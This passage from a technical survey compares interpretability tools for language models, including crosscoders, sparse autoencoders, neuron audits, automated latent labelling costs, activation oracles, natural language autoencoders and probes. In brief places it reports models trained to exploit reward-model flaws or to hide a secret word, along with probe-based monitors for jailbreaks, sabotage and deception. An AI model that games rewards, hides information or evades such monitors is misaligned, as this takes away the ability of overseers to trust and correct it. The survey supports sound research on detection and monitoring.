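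In a simple implementation, the number of operations also grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues avoided most of these operations with sparse kernels, software that multiplies only the decoder weights of active latents. In the CLT with 4.4 billion weights, decoding every latent would take about 4.1 billion multiplications per token, while decoding 150 active latents takes about 2.3 million. The encoder still has to check every latent, which takes about 0.3 billion multiplications, but each latent reads only one layer, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

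Sparse kernels don't reduce the memory needed for the weights. The team split the decoder weights across many chips, so each held only part of the CLT. The more common approach gives every chip a full copy and different data, but then the chips have to exchange updates for all the weights at every step.

To shorten training, they started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. Their training method orders the latents so that the first few thousand work as a small dictionary, so they took only the first latents from each layer. Joining these produced many duplicates, so they went through the layers in order, and whenever they chose a latent, they removed the most similar one from each later dictionary. They measured similarity as the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

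The combined dictionary started with more active latents than McDougall and colleagues wanted, so they lowered the target L0 gradually over 50,000 steps. The latents' directions in a crosscoder trained this way stayed fairly close to where they had started. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer dictionary needs, but it could also mean that training rarely moves latents far from their starting point. Comparing the result with a crosscoder started from random weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

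#### What does a CLT add?

Researchers mainly use a CLT to trace how a model reaches a particular prediction. They run one prompt, collect the active latents and estimate how much each contributes to later latents and to the predicted token. They then remove the latents that contribute little. The result is called an attribution graph.

A CLT should give smaller graphs than separate transcoders, because one of its latents can replace a chain of similar latents repeated across layers. McDougall and colleagues compared the two and found that CLT graphs generally had fewer latents and fewer links. In the one example they plot, a prompt for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, the CLT needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the total influence.

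Adding skip connections to both designs reduced reconstruction error and made the graphs smaller. Each connection is a linear map from an MLP's input to its output, which handles the simplest part of the computation. Together, the connections add only about 34 million weights for the 1B model.

A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose layer 4 writes a direction that represents French, and layer 8 reads it and strengthens it. A cross-layer transcoder can attribute layer 8's output directly to the latent at layer 4, so the graph leaves out a step the model takes.

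### Dictionaries with mostly empty directions

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces the number of weights in each latent. Before training, the method randomly picks a few positions in each latent's direction to train and fixes the rest at zero. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights.

For Qwen2.5-3B, each activation has 2,048 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 latents. An ordinary decoder has 33.6 million weights. With seven non-zero positions per latent, it has 114,688, which is 293 times fewer. The results depend heavily on the model. These are the shares of prediction loss recovered with 64 active latents per token:

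| Model and layer | Ordinary SAE | 102 positions (20 times fewer weights) | 7 positions (293 times fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 6 | 0.952 | 0.816 | 0.576 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.958 | 0.758 | 0.608 |

At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest version keeps 84% of the ordinary dictionary's score. In Llama-3.2-1B it keeps only about 60–63%.

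Mendoza-Smith also compared dictionaries with equal numbers of weights. An ordinary dictionary with 240 latents recovered slightly more of the loss than a sparse one with 16,384 latents and 30 positions each, scoring 0.906 against 0.894 on Qwen and 0.767 against 0.707 on Llama. Much of this gap came from the encoder. When the active latents were chosen by a search about 140 times slower than the encoder, the gap almost closed on Llama and slightly reversed on Qwen. A dictionary of 240 latents would be of little use for listing concepts, so its good score is another reason not to rely on loss recovered.

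Latents with very few positions also seem harder to interpret. Two language models rated the coherence of 25 latents from each Pythia-70M dictionary on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.59 for the ordinary dictionary and 3.72 with 200 positions, but 2.83 with seven.

For a team that wants to cover every layer, this method reduces one of the smaller resource demands, the storage for dictionary weights. In the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 9B, the 42 dictionaries take about 157 gigabytes, while their training activations take 4.3 pebibytes. Smaller dictionaries would be easier to share or to hold in memory together. But the experiments show only that the method stores fewer weights, not that training takes less compute.

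### Reading the MLP neurons directly

An MLP already has much the same structure as a dictionary. Its hidden layer contains neurons, and each neuron has a fixed vector that the MLP adds to its output in proportion to the neuron's activation:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n + b

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its vector. An SAE decoder has the same form, except that the model itself learned these neurons and computes with them. Reading them needs no dictionary training and leaves no reconstruction error.

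Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran standard SAE tests on the neurons of five models. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token. These are some results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
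| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Automated interpretation score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy of probes on the latents or neurons | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removal of a misleading association | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The interpretation scores are close, and the uncertainty Ye and colleagues report for each score is much larger than the gaps between the scores. Neurons also don't split a simple concept, such as "starts with S", across several units. SAEs did better on the last test, which checks whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from confusing two associated properties, such as gender and profession. But Ye and colleagues found that test unstable.

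The neurons' good scores come partly from two different ways of using them. All the neurons together reproduce the MLP exactly, but many are active at once. The ten strongest neurons score almost as well as the SAE on automated interpretation, but they explain only 16% of the variance. The main reason to train an SAE is to get good reconstruction from a few active units, and neither version of the neurons provides that. Random neurons also score 0.679 on automated interpretation, so the test has the same weakness here as with dictionaries for random models.

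The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in Gemma 2 2B fire above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens. With 9,216 neurons in each MLP, that is roughly 900 to 2,300 per token, whereas an SAE normally uses a few hundred latents at most. But Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and use neurons to trace circuits. The two results are compatible if most active neurons have little effect on any one prediction.

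A small human check also found neurons and SAE latents about equally hard to interpret. A member of Ye and colleagues' team read ten texts for each of 50 units per method, without knowing which method each unit came from. The rater found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, 35 of the 50 SAE latents and 23 of the 50 transcoder latents. The transcoder did better mostly because of latents for surface patterns, such as single words.

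Most transcoder latents differ from every neuron. About 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron's vector, and only 3.2% closely matched a neuron, with a cosine above 0.9. The transcoder may have separated neurons into simpler parts, or it may have found patterns that the MLP doesn't use. Ye and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

We can't count a layer's concepts by counting its neurons either. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 MLP neurons at every layer because its designers chose that number, just as researchers choose the width of an SAE.

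### Do most neurons have one main meaning?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes a much stronger claim for neurons. The blog thezvi quotes its main figures, which are given for neuron poles. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

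Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts only because researchers haven't found what their inputs have in common. He now thinks a well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts, detects V-shapes. Other neurons start with one meaning and gain related ones, such as a neuron that responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". If he is right, superposition is a much less important cause of neurons that seem to mix concepts than most researchers have assumed.

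As thezvi points out, the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues could interpret in their 2023 OpenAI study. The two figures come from different models, and the 2023 project scored automatically written descriptions instead of judging whether a neuron had one main job.

A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The standard error is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. But better tools, a looser standard or both could have contributed, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

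The main disagreement is over what counts as a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He says several of the essay's examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

Ye and colleagues' human rater found no clear pattern in 72% of the neurons sampled, while Cammarata leaves only 2–4% unexplained. The models differ greatly in size, and Cammarata believes that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He may also have spent more effort on each neuron than a rater with ten texts could. But someone who looks long enough for a common theme will often find one, even among unrelated examples.

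Automated interpretation could test this if it included weak activations. Running the same test on SAE latents and on neurons with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the search itself. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper.

Nanda also worries that descriptions of neurons may be incomplete. Knowing a neuron's main function doesn't reveal everything it does in combination with others, and a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a harmful plan. A description that covers only strong activations might miss that role.

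Even if nearly every neuron had one clear job, neurons would show only what each MLP contributes. Researchers would still need a probe or a dictionary to find out which concepts are present in the residual stream after a given layer. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the MLPs' neurons, about 240,000 in total, all write to a stream with only 2,304 dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap, and the attention sublayers add more vectors.

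## What does it cost to name the concepts?

Probes start from named concepts, but a dictionary's latents need names after training. Labelling costs therefore grow with the number of concepts for probes, and with dictionary width times the number of layers for dictionaries. Language models now do most of the naming. With a good commercial model, describing a latent costs a fraction of a cent, and testing the description thoroughly costs about six cents.

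### Labels for probes and names for latents

Suppose a person earns $20 an hour and needs 30 seconds to decide whether a text is in French. Labelling 1,000 texts takes about eight hours and costs $167. The researcher can use the same labels to train a French probe at one layer of Gemma 2 9B or at all 42, so the labelling cost doesn't depend on the number of layers. Labelling texts for a thousand concepts of this kind would cost $167,000.

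Many probe studies cost much less because they use datasets that already have labels. A language model can also do the labelling. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 1,000 labels cost about 68 cents if each requires a 100-token text, 100 tokens of instructions and a five-token answer. Someone still has to check the results, since reviewers rejected 61 of Henry's 180 text pairs.

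For dictionaries, every extra layer adds a new set of latents to describe. In the earlier example with 425,984 latents across 26 layers, a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 35,500 hours, or 18 years of full-time work. Removing latents that repeat between layers first would shorten the list.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but OpenAI reported that descriptions written by human contractors were better. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a human's. An earlier comparison by EleutherAI, where most of that team worked, used only 35 latents described by one person, so it could not have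 detected a small difference.

### How a language model names a latent

The first step is to collect examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its dictionaries, and recorded where each latent fired. One run collects examples for every latent at every layer. For 26 dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, this run takes about 4% of the compute needed to train one dictionary.

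Rare latents may not fire often enough, though. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents at each layer never fired on this text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionaries' training data, only 1% never fired. Some latents that seem to have no meaning may therefore fire on different text.

In the second step, a language model reads some of the examples and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the tokens on which the latent fired and listing their activation strengths. If the passages all come from the latent's strongest activations, the description tends to be precise but too narrow to cover weaker ones. If they come from the whole range, the description covers more activations but can become too vague. Asking the model to reason step by step took more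 compute and didn't clearly help.

The third step is to test the description on new text. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Simulation can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description says only that the latent fires on "stop", the simulator predicts activity at every "stop". Researchers usually ran the test mainly on passages where the latent fires, so they would rarely see the mistake.

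Paulo and colleagues instead treat the description as a classifier and test whether it can separate passages where the latent fires from passages where it doesn't. This test, which they call detection, shows whether the description identifies the right kind of passage. McDougall and colleagues used a version of it for Gemma Scope 2. A related test, fuzzing, shows whether the description identifies the right words. In fuzzing, the language model has to distinguish passages with the correct tokens marked from passages with the wrong ones marked.

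Neither test fully solves the problem with "stop". A random passage where the latent doesn't fire will rarely contain "stop", so the broad description still separates most passages correctly. A stricter test would include passages with "stop" but no "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI suggests finding such passages using latents with similar directions.

People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, as a check on the tests. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

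### What have researchers paid?

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of describing and testing 1.5 million latents for GPT-2. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The new methods cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or $1,300 with Llama 3.1.

Most of the saving came from switching the test from simulation to classification. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, simulation cost $96,000 per million latents and classification cost $2,540, or 38 times less. Using the smaller GPT-4o mini for classification cut the cost by another factor of 20, to $125.

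These figures cover only five test passages per latent. Paulo and colleagues also published costs for 100 passages:

| Test with 100 passages | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
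| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which providers of the best closed models don't supply. Using a small embedding model to compare passages with descriptions is cheaper than any of these methods, at about $50 per 100,000 latents. But its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.32, so it is better for initial screening than for final scoring.

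Paulo and colleagues also give a much lower figure of $200 per million latents, but this covers only writing the descriptions and looks too low even for that. The 40 passages for each latent alone contain 1,280 tokens, so a total of $200 would require a price of at most 16 cents per million tokens. At the price implied by the Llama costs in the table, about 34 cents, the total would be at least $435.

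Prices per token have not fallen everywhere since then. The 2024 figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet match a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same price Anthropic listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Buyers got a stronger model for the same money, but had to choose a smaller one to reduce the bill. A smaller model may be enough for this task, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B.

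### The bill for one layer and for 26

The cost of describing and testing every latent is

cost = N × L × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)

Here N is the number of latents per layer and L is the number of layers. T_in and T_out are the total input and output tokens used to describe and test each latent, and p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token.

Take 16,384 latents per layer and the 2026 price of $3 and $15 per million tokens. EleutherAI measured about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens for a description. Adding a fuzzing test with 100 passages gives 20,563 input tokens and 279 output tokens, so each latent costs

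20,563 × $0.000003 + 279 × $0.000015 ≈ $0.066

Naming the latents in one layer then costs $1,079, and naming those in 26 layers costs $28,061. This estimate assumes that every latent fires often enough to be described, that each gets one description and one test, and that the token counts from other models and dictionaries apply here. It leaves out any discounts and the compute for collecting the passages.

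The amount of testing changes the result far more than the description does:

| Work on each latent | One layer | 26 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | $55 | $1,400 |
| Description and 5-passage classification | $96 | $2,500 |
| Description and 100-passage fuzzing | $1,080 | $28,100 |
| Description and 100-passage simulation, token by token | $36,000 | $935,000 |

About 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens for fuzzing repeat from one request to the next, so they can be cached. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the bill for 26 layers would fall from $28,100 to about $11,700. At the Llama price of 34 cents per million tokens, the bill would be about $3,000 even without caching.

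Larger suites cost far more to label. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries of 262,144 latents at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Describing the residual-stream latents at one sparsity level, with the 100-passage test, would cost about $1.1 million. Including the MLP and attention outputs would triple that.

A random sample of latents is enough to compare layers. Describing 500 latents from each of 26 layers would cost about $860 at the same price. If the standard deviation of scores across latents is 0.15, each layer's average score would have a standard error of less than 0.01. Describing every latent is necessary only for finding particular concepts or working out which concepts a dictionary contains.

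### Why do late latents need different descriptions?

Some late latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, like the invented "Paris" latent earlier. EleutherAI found a real example in a small Pythia model, a latent that fired on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. The language model writing the descriptions couldn't explain the latent from those examples. But the latent's direction promoted "her", "she" and "herself", and given that list, the language model could describe it as promoting female pronouns.

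Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent at layer 32 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model write words related to reputation. Among the latents they tested at that layer, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly easier-to-explain effects on the output. They also found that average scores based on input text stayed about level after the first few layers. So latents defined by their effects exist, but they don't seem common enough to lower the average for late layers.

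Descriptions based on input text can also be wrong about what a unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the descriptions named.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to describe latents by their effects on the model's output. VocabProj uses the logit lens to find the 50 tokens a latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, then has a language model summarise them. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random prompts, with and without the latent held at a high value, and summarises the tokens whose scores change most.

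To test the descriptions, they amplified one latent while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random latents. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Source of the description | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Text that activates the latent | 49.2% |
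| VocabProj | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points. VocabProj improved on the usual method by 7.3 points, averaged over all layers. It gradually improved with depth, so the gain is probably larger than average in late layers and smaller in early ones.

Descriptions based on activating text were still better at predicting which inputs make a latent fire. Combining both kinds of information worked best, beating the best single method by 6–10% on both tests for Gemma 2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two together show that it stands for things like trade wars and bidding wars.

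Latents' effects on the model's output can also help describe those that seem dead. The team took 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on the usual text sample, and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP ones. In most cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

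VocabProj takes little compute because it needs just one matrix multiplication per latent and no text. TokenChange also takes little compute for a single latent, but it uses 1,024 tokens of prompts per latent, which comes to 436 million tokens for 26 layers of 16,384 latents. That is about 44 times as much text as Paulo and colleagues used in their 10-million-token run, which covered every latent at once. For a whole model, VocabProj combined with activating text is therefore probably the better choice.

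Both methods struggle with latents that have no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

#### Descriptions that take several attempts

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing descriptions of a latent, writes prompts to test them and revises them. Its descriptions of latents in Gemma 2 models were better than those written in a single attempt. But if an agent wrote ten descriptions per latent and tested each on 100 passages, one layer of 16,384 latents would cost about $10,800 instead of $1,080. An agent therefore makes more sense for a few important latents than for every latent at every layer.

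*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in a structured language instead of free text. These descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent. Their structure also gives a measure of each latent's complexity, which researchers can compare across layers.

### Models that describe activations directly

Researchers can also train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in words. This avoids naming a dictionary's latents, but the model must then write a separate description for each activation a researcher wants to understand.

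*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trains a model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt contains the layer number, placeholder tokens for the activations and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, the method scales the activation to match the size of the oracle's residual stream and adds it there after an early layer. The training tasks include classifying text, answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

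One oracle can cover several layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model, though they mainly tested them at 50%. Training on about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens, took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, those runs cost about $30 and $270. Even training a separate oracle for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers would cost only about $1,100.

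The oracles were useful for finding hidden information. One test used models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained in a 2025 study to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. It still failed in most cases, so an oracle's answer is only a lead that needs checking.

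A correct answer from an activation oracle doesn't show that the model represents the concept. If asked whether a text is in French, the oracle could reconstruct the words "le pain" from the activation and work out the language itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper also identifies problems with the usual training data and proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and token positions at once.

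#### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need questions with known answers. Two language models are trained together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) is like an SAE with a few paragraphs of text in place of the active latents.

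Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the second keeps only the layers up to the one the NLA reads. Without further preparation, the copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

Each NLA reads one layer, which in most experiments was two-thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer affected what the NLA could find. One test used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An NLA just before the midpoint explicitly mentioned reward-model biases, while one at two-thirds depth mentioned specific biases but never connected them to reward models.

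Covering every layer of a 26-layer model with NLAs would therefore take 26 full copies of the model and 26 partial ones, which together have about as many weights as 39 or 40 full copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no dollar figure for training and say they chose each model's training budget pragmatically. They also trained oracles from a simpler starting point, which took less compute and often worked about as well.

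The amount of text would also be a problem. Each description can contain up to about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 1,000-token conversation at each of 26 layers could produce 13 million tokens. Describing them at just one layer could still produce 500,000, so researchers have to choose which tokens to look at.

#### Invented details

NLAs often make false claims about the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the general subject right but named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. As in this example, claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

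We can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model represents internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

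Activation oracles also produce made-up details. When the same researchers asked one why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, the oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. They also found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10% in either direction. They consider made-up details harder to spot in an oracle's output than in an NLA's, because the question itself suggests a plausible answer.

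Neither method gives a list of a layer's concepts. If one token's description mentions "French" and another's mentions "a Romance language", someone still has to decide whether these are one concept or two.

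## How many layers does each use need?

The number of layers worth covering depends on the task. A probe for a known concept often does well at one carefully chosen layer, and somewhat better using several. Steering a model can work at a single layer, and in the clearest comparison an earlier layer worked better than a late one. Of these uses, only tracing a computation needs a dictionary at every layer, so it is the main reason to build a full suite.

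### Detecting a known concept

One layer may be enough for a company that wants to know, while its model is writing, whether the answer is harmful or made up. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. The probes' average AUROC was 0.933 at layer 20 and 0.942 at layer 31. Difference-of-means probes did better at layer 20 (0.955) than at layer 31 (0.921).

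Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared the best single layer with all layers combined. They trained a probe at every layer and measured how far each activation extends along the probe's direction. For the 32-layer Llama-3.1 8B, one direction per layer gives 32 numbers for each text, and a second predictor learns how to combine them. The next table gives accuracies on tests related to hallucinations (plausible but false statements) when both the probes and the second predictor use linear regression.

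| Test | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general questions | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

Combining layers helped on three of the four tests. The exception, HaluEval-Wild, had only 50 test questions, and its scores varied by several points between random splits of the data.

A better probe at one layer can make up for the missing layers. On AgentHarm, a test for harmful content, linear regression on Llama-3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.669 at the best layer and 0.825 with all layers combined. But a non-linear probe scored 0.850 at a single layer, higher than any of the combinations. On TruthGen, a test for untruthful answers, combining the same model's layers made almost no difference.

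Combining layers could help because the best layer for detecting a concept varies with the text. Lawson and colleagues found that a latent often fires at different layers on different tokens, so a probe at a fixed layer may miss a concept that is detectable at a neighbouring layer.

#### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information out of a model, uses many layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from these layers into one long vector and trains a single linear probe on it. The probe reads every layer by default, and versions with fewer layers did consistently worse. In a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, such a probe would have 42 × 3,584 weights, or about 150,000. A probe that large could overfit a small dataset, but Anthropic can generate large amounts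 of labelled text with language models.

The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. This takes less than a fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange with one larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

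*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a compromise for detecting sabotage and deception, which uses linear probes at six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 9B, these would be layers 13, 18, 23, 28, 34 and 38. The method fits each probe separately and divides each layer's activations by their typical size, so that all six layers are on a similar scale.

Google also uses probes in production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Part of the appeal is speed, because a probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on Llama-3.2 3B with separate models that screen each prompt first. The slowest kind of probe was more than twice as fast as the smallest screening model (780 million parameters) and used 1 GB less memory.

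### What do detectors cost to run?

A detector that watches a deployed model adds compute to every token. Gemma 2 9B itself takes about 18 billion operations per token. Reading one probe or one SAE latent takes a multiplication and an addition for each of the 3,584 numbers in the activation. All the figures in this table are arithmetic:

| What runs on each token | Operations | Share of the model's own compute |
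|---|---|---|
| One linear probe at all 42 layers | 0.3 million | 0.002% |
| 1,000 linear probes at one layer | 7 million | 0.04% |
| 1,000 linear probes at six layers | 43 million | 0.2% |
| 1,000 linear probes at all 42 layers | 0.3 billion | 1.7% |
| SAE encoder with 131,072 latents at one layer | 0.94 billion | 5% |
| SAE encoder with 16,384 latents at all 42 layers | 4.9 billion | 27% |
| SAE encoder with 131,072 latents at all 42 layers | 39 billion | 219% |

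Compute is no reason to limit probes to a few layers, either in training or in use. But running wide SAEs at every layer would more than triple the compute for each token. The encoders would also need about 39 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, compared with about 18 GB for the model. After 48 billion tokens, encoding would have taken as much compute as training the dictionaries.

A detector that needs only a few latents can avoid most of this computation. In a JumpReLU dictionary, each latent has its own threshold, so software can calculate one latent without the others. Wu and colleagues note that this doesn't work with TopK, which has to compare all the latents to find the largest. Reading 100 chosen JumpReLU latents takes about 0.7 million operations per token.

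In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a hallucination detector of this kind. It reads 100 latents from a few layers of Gemma 2 9B, using JumpReLU dictionaries with 131,072 latents each. To choose the layers, they measured the squared distance between a text's latent activations and the average for factual texts. Hallucinated and factual texts differed little on this measure in early layers but sharply in late ones.

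But activations also tend to grow with depth. Doubling their size quadruples the squared distances, even if the two kinds of text are no easier to tell apart. Chen and colleagues also report a difference of 1.64 standard deviations, which doesn't depend on scale, so the signal is probably real, though it's less certain how sharply it rises with depth.

### Do SAE latents beat plain probes?

A detector that reads only a few latents still needs a trained dictionary. Training one would be worthwhile if latents made better detectors than directions learned straight from labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes did best, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1 8B.

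To build an SAE probe for each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then picked whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe did best on validation data for each task. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. With that addition, they would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks.

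SAE probes showed no consistent gain over ordinary probes when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, though a dictionary already separates many concepts and so might have helped. They also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and its AUROC fell to 0.64.

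Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the ordinary probes in that comparison were too weak. In their own tests, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

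Poor descriptions explain much of the weak performance of SAEs in other tests. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by their published descriptions, the average AUROC was 0.695. Choosing them with labelled examples raised it to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of difference-of-means probes. The dictionaries contained latents that could detect most of the concepts, but choosing by description often picked the wrong ones. But a team with labelled examples can train a probe directly.

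### Steering a model

Steering usually means adding a concept direction to the activations while the model writes. Wu and colleagues did this at one layer at a time. A language model rated whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and they combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
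|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
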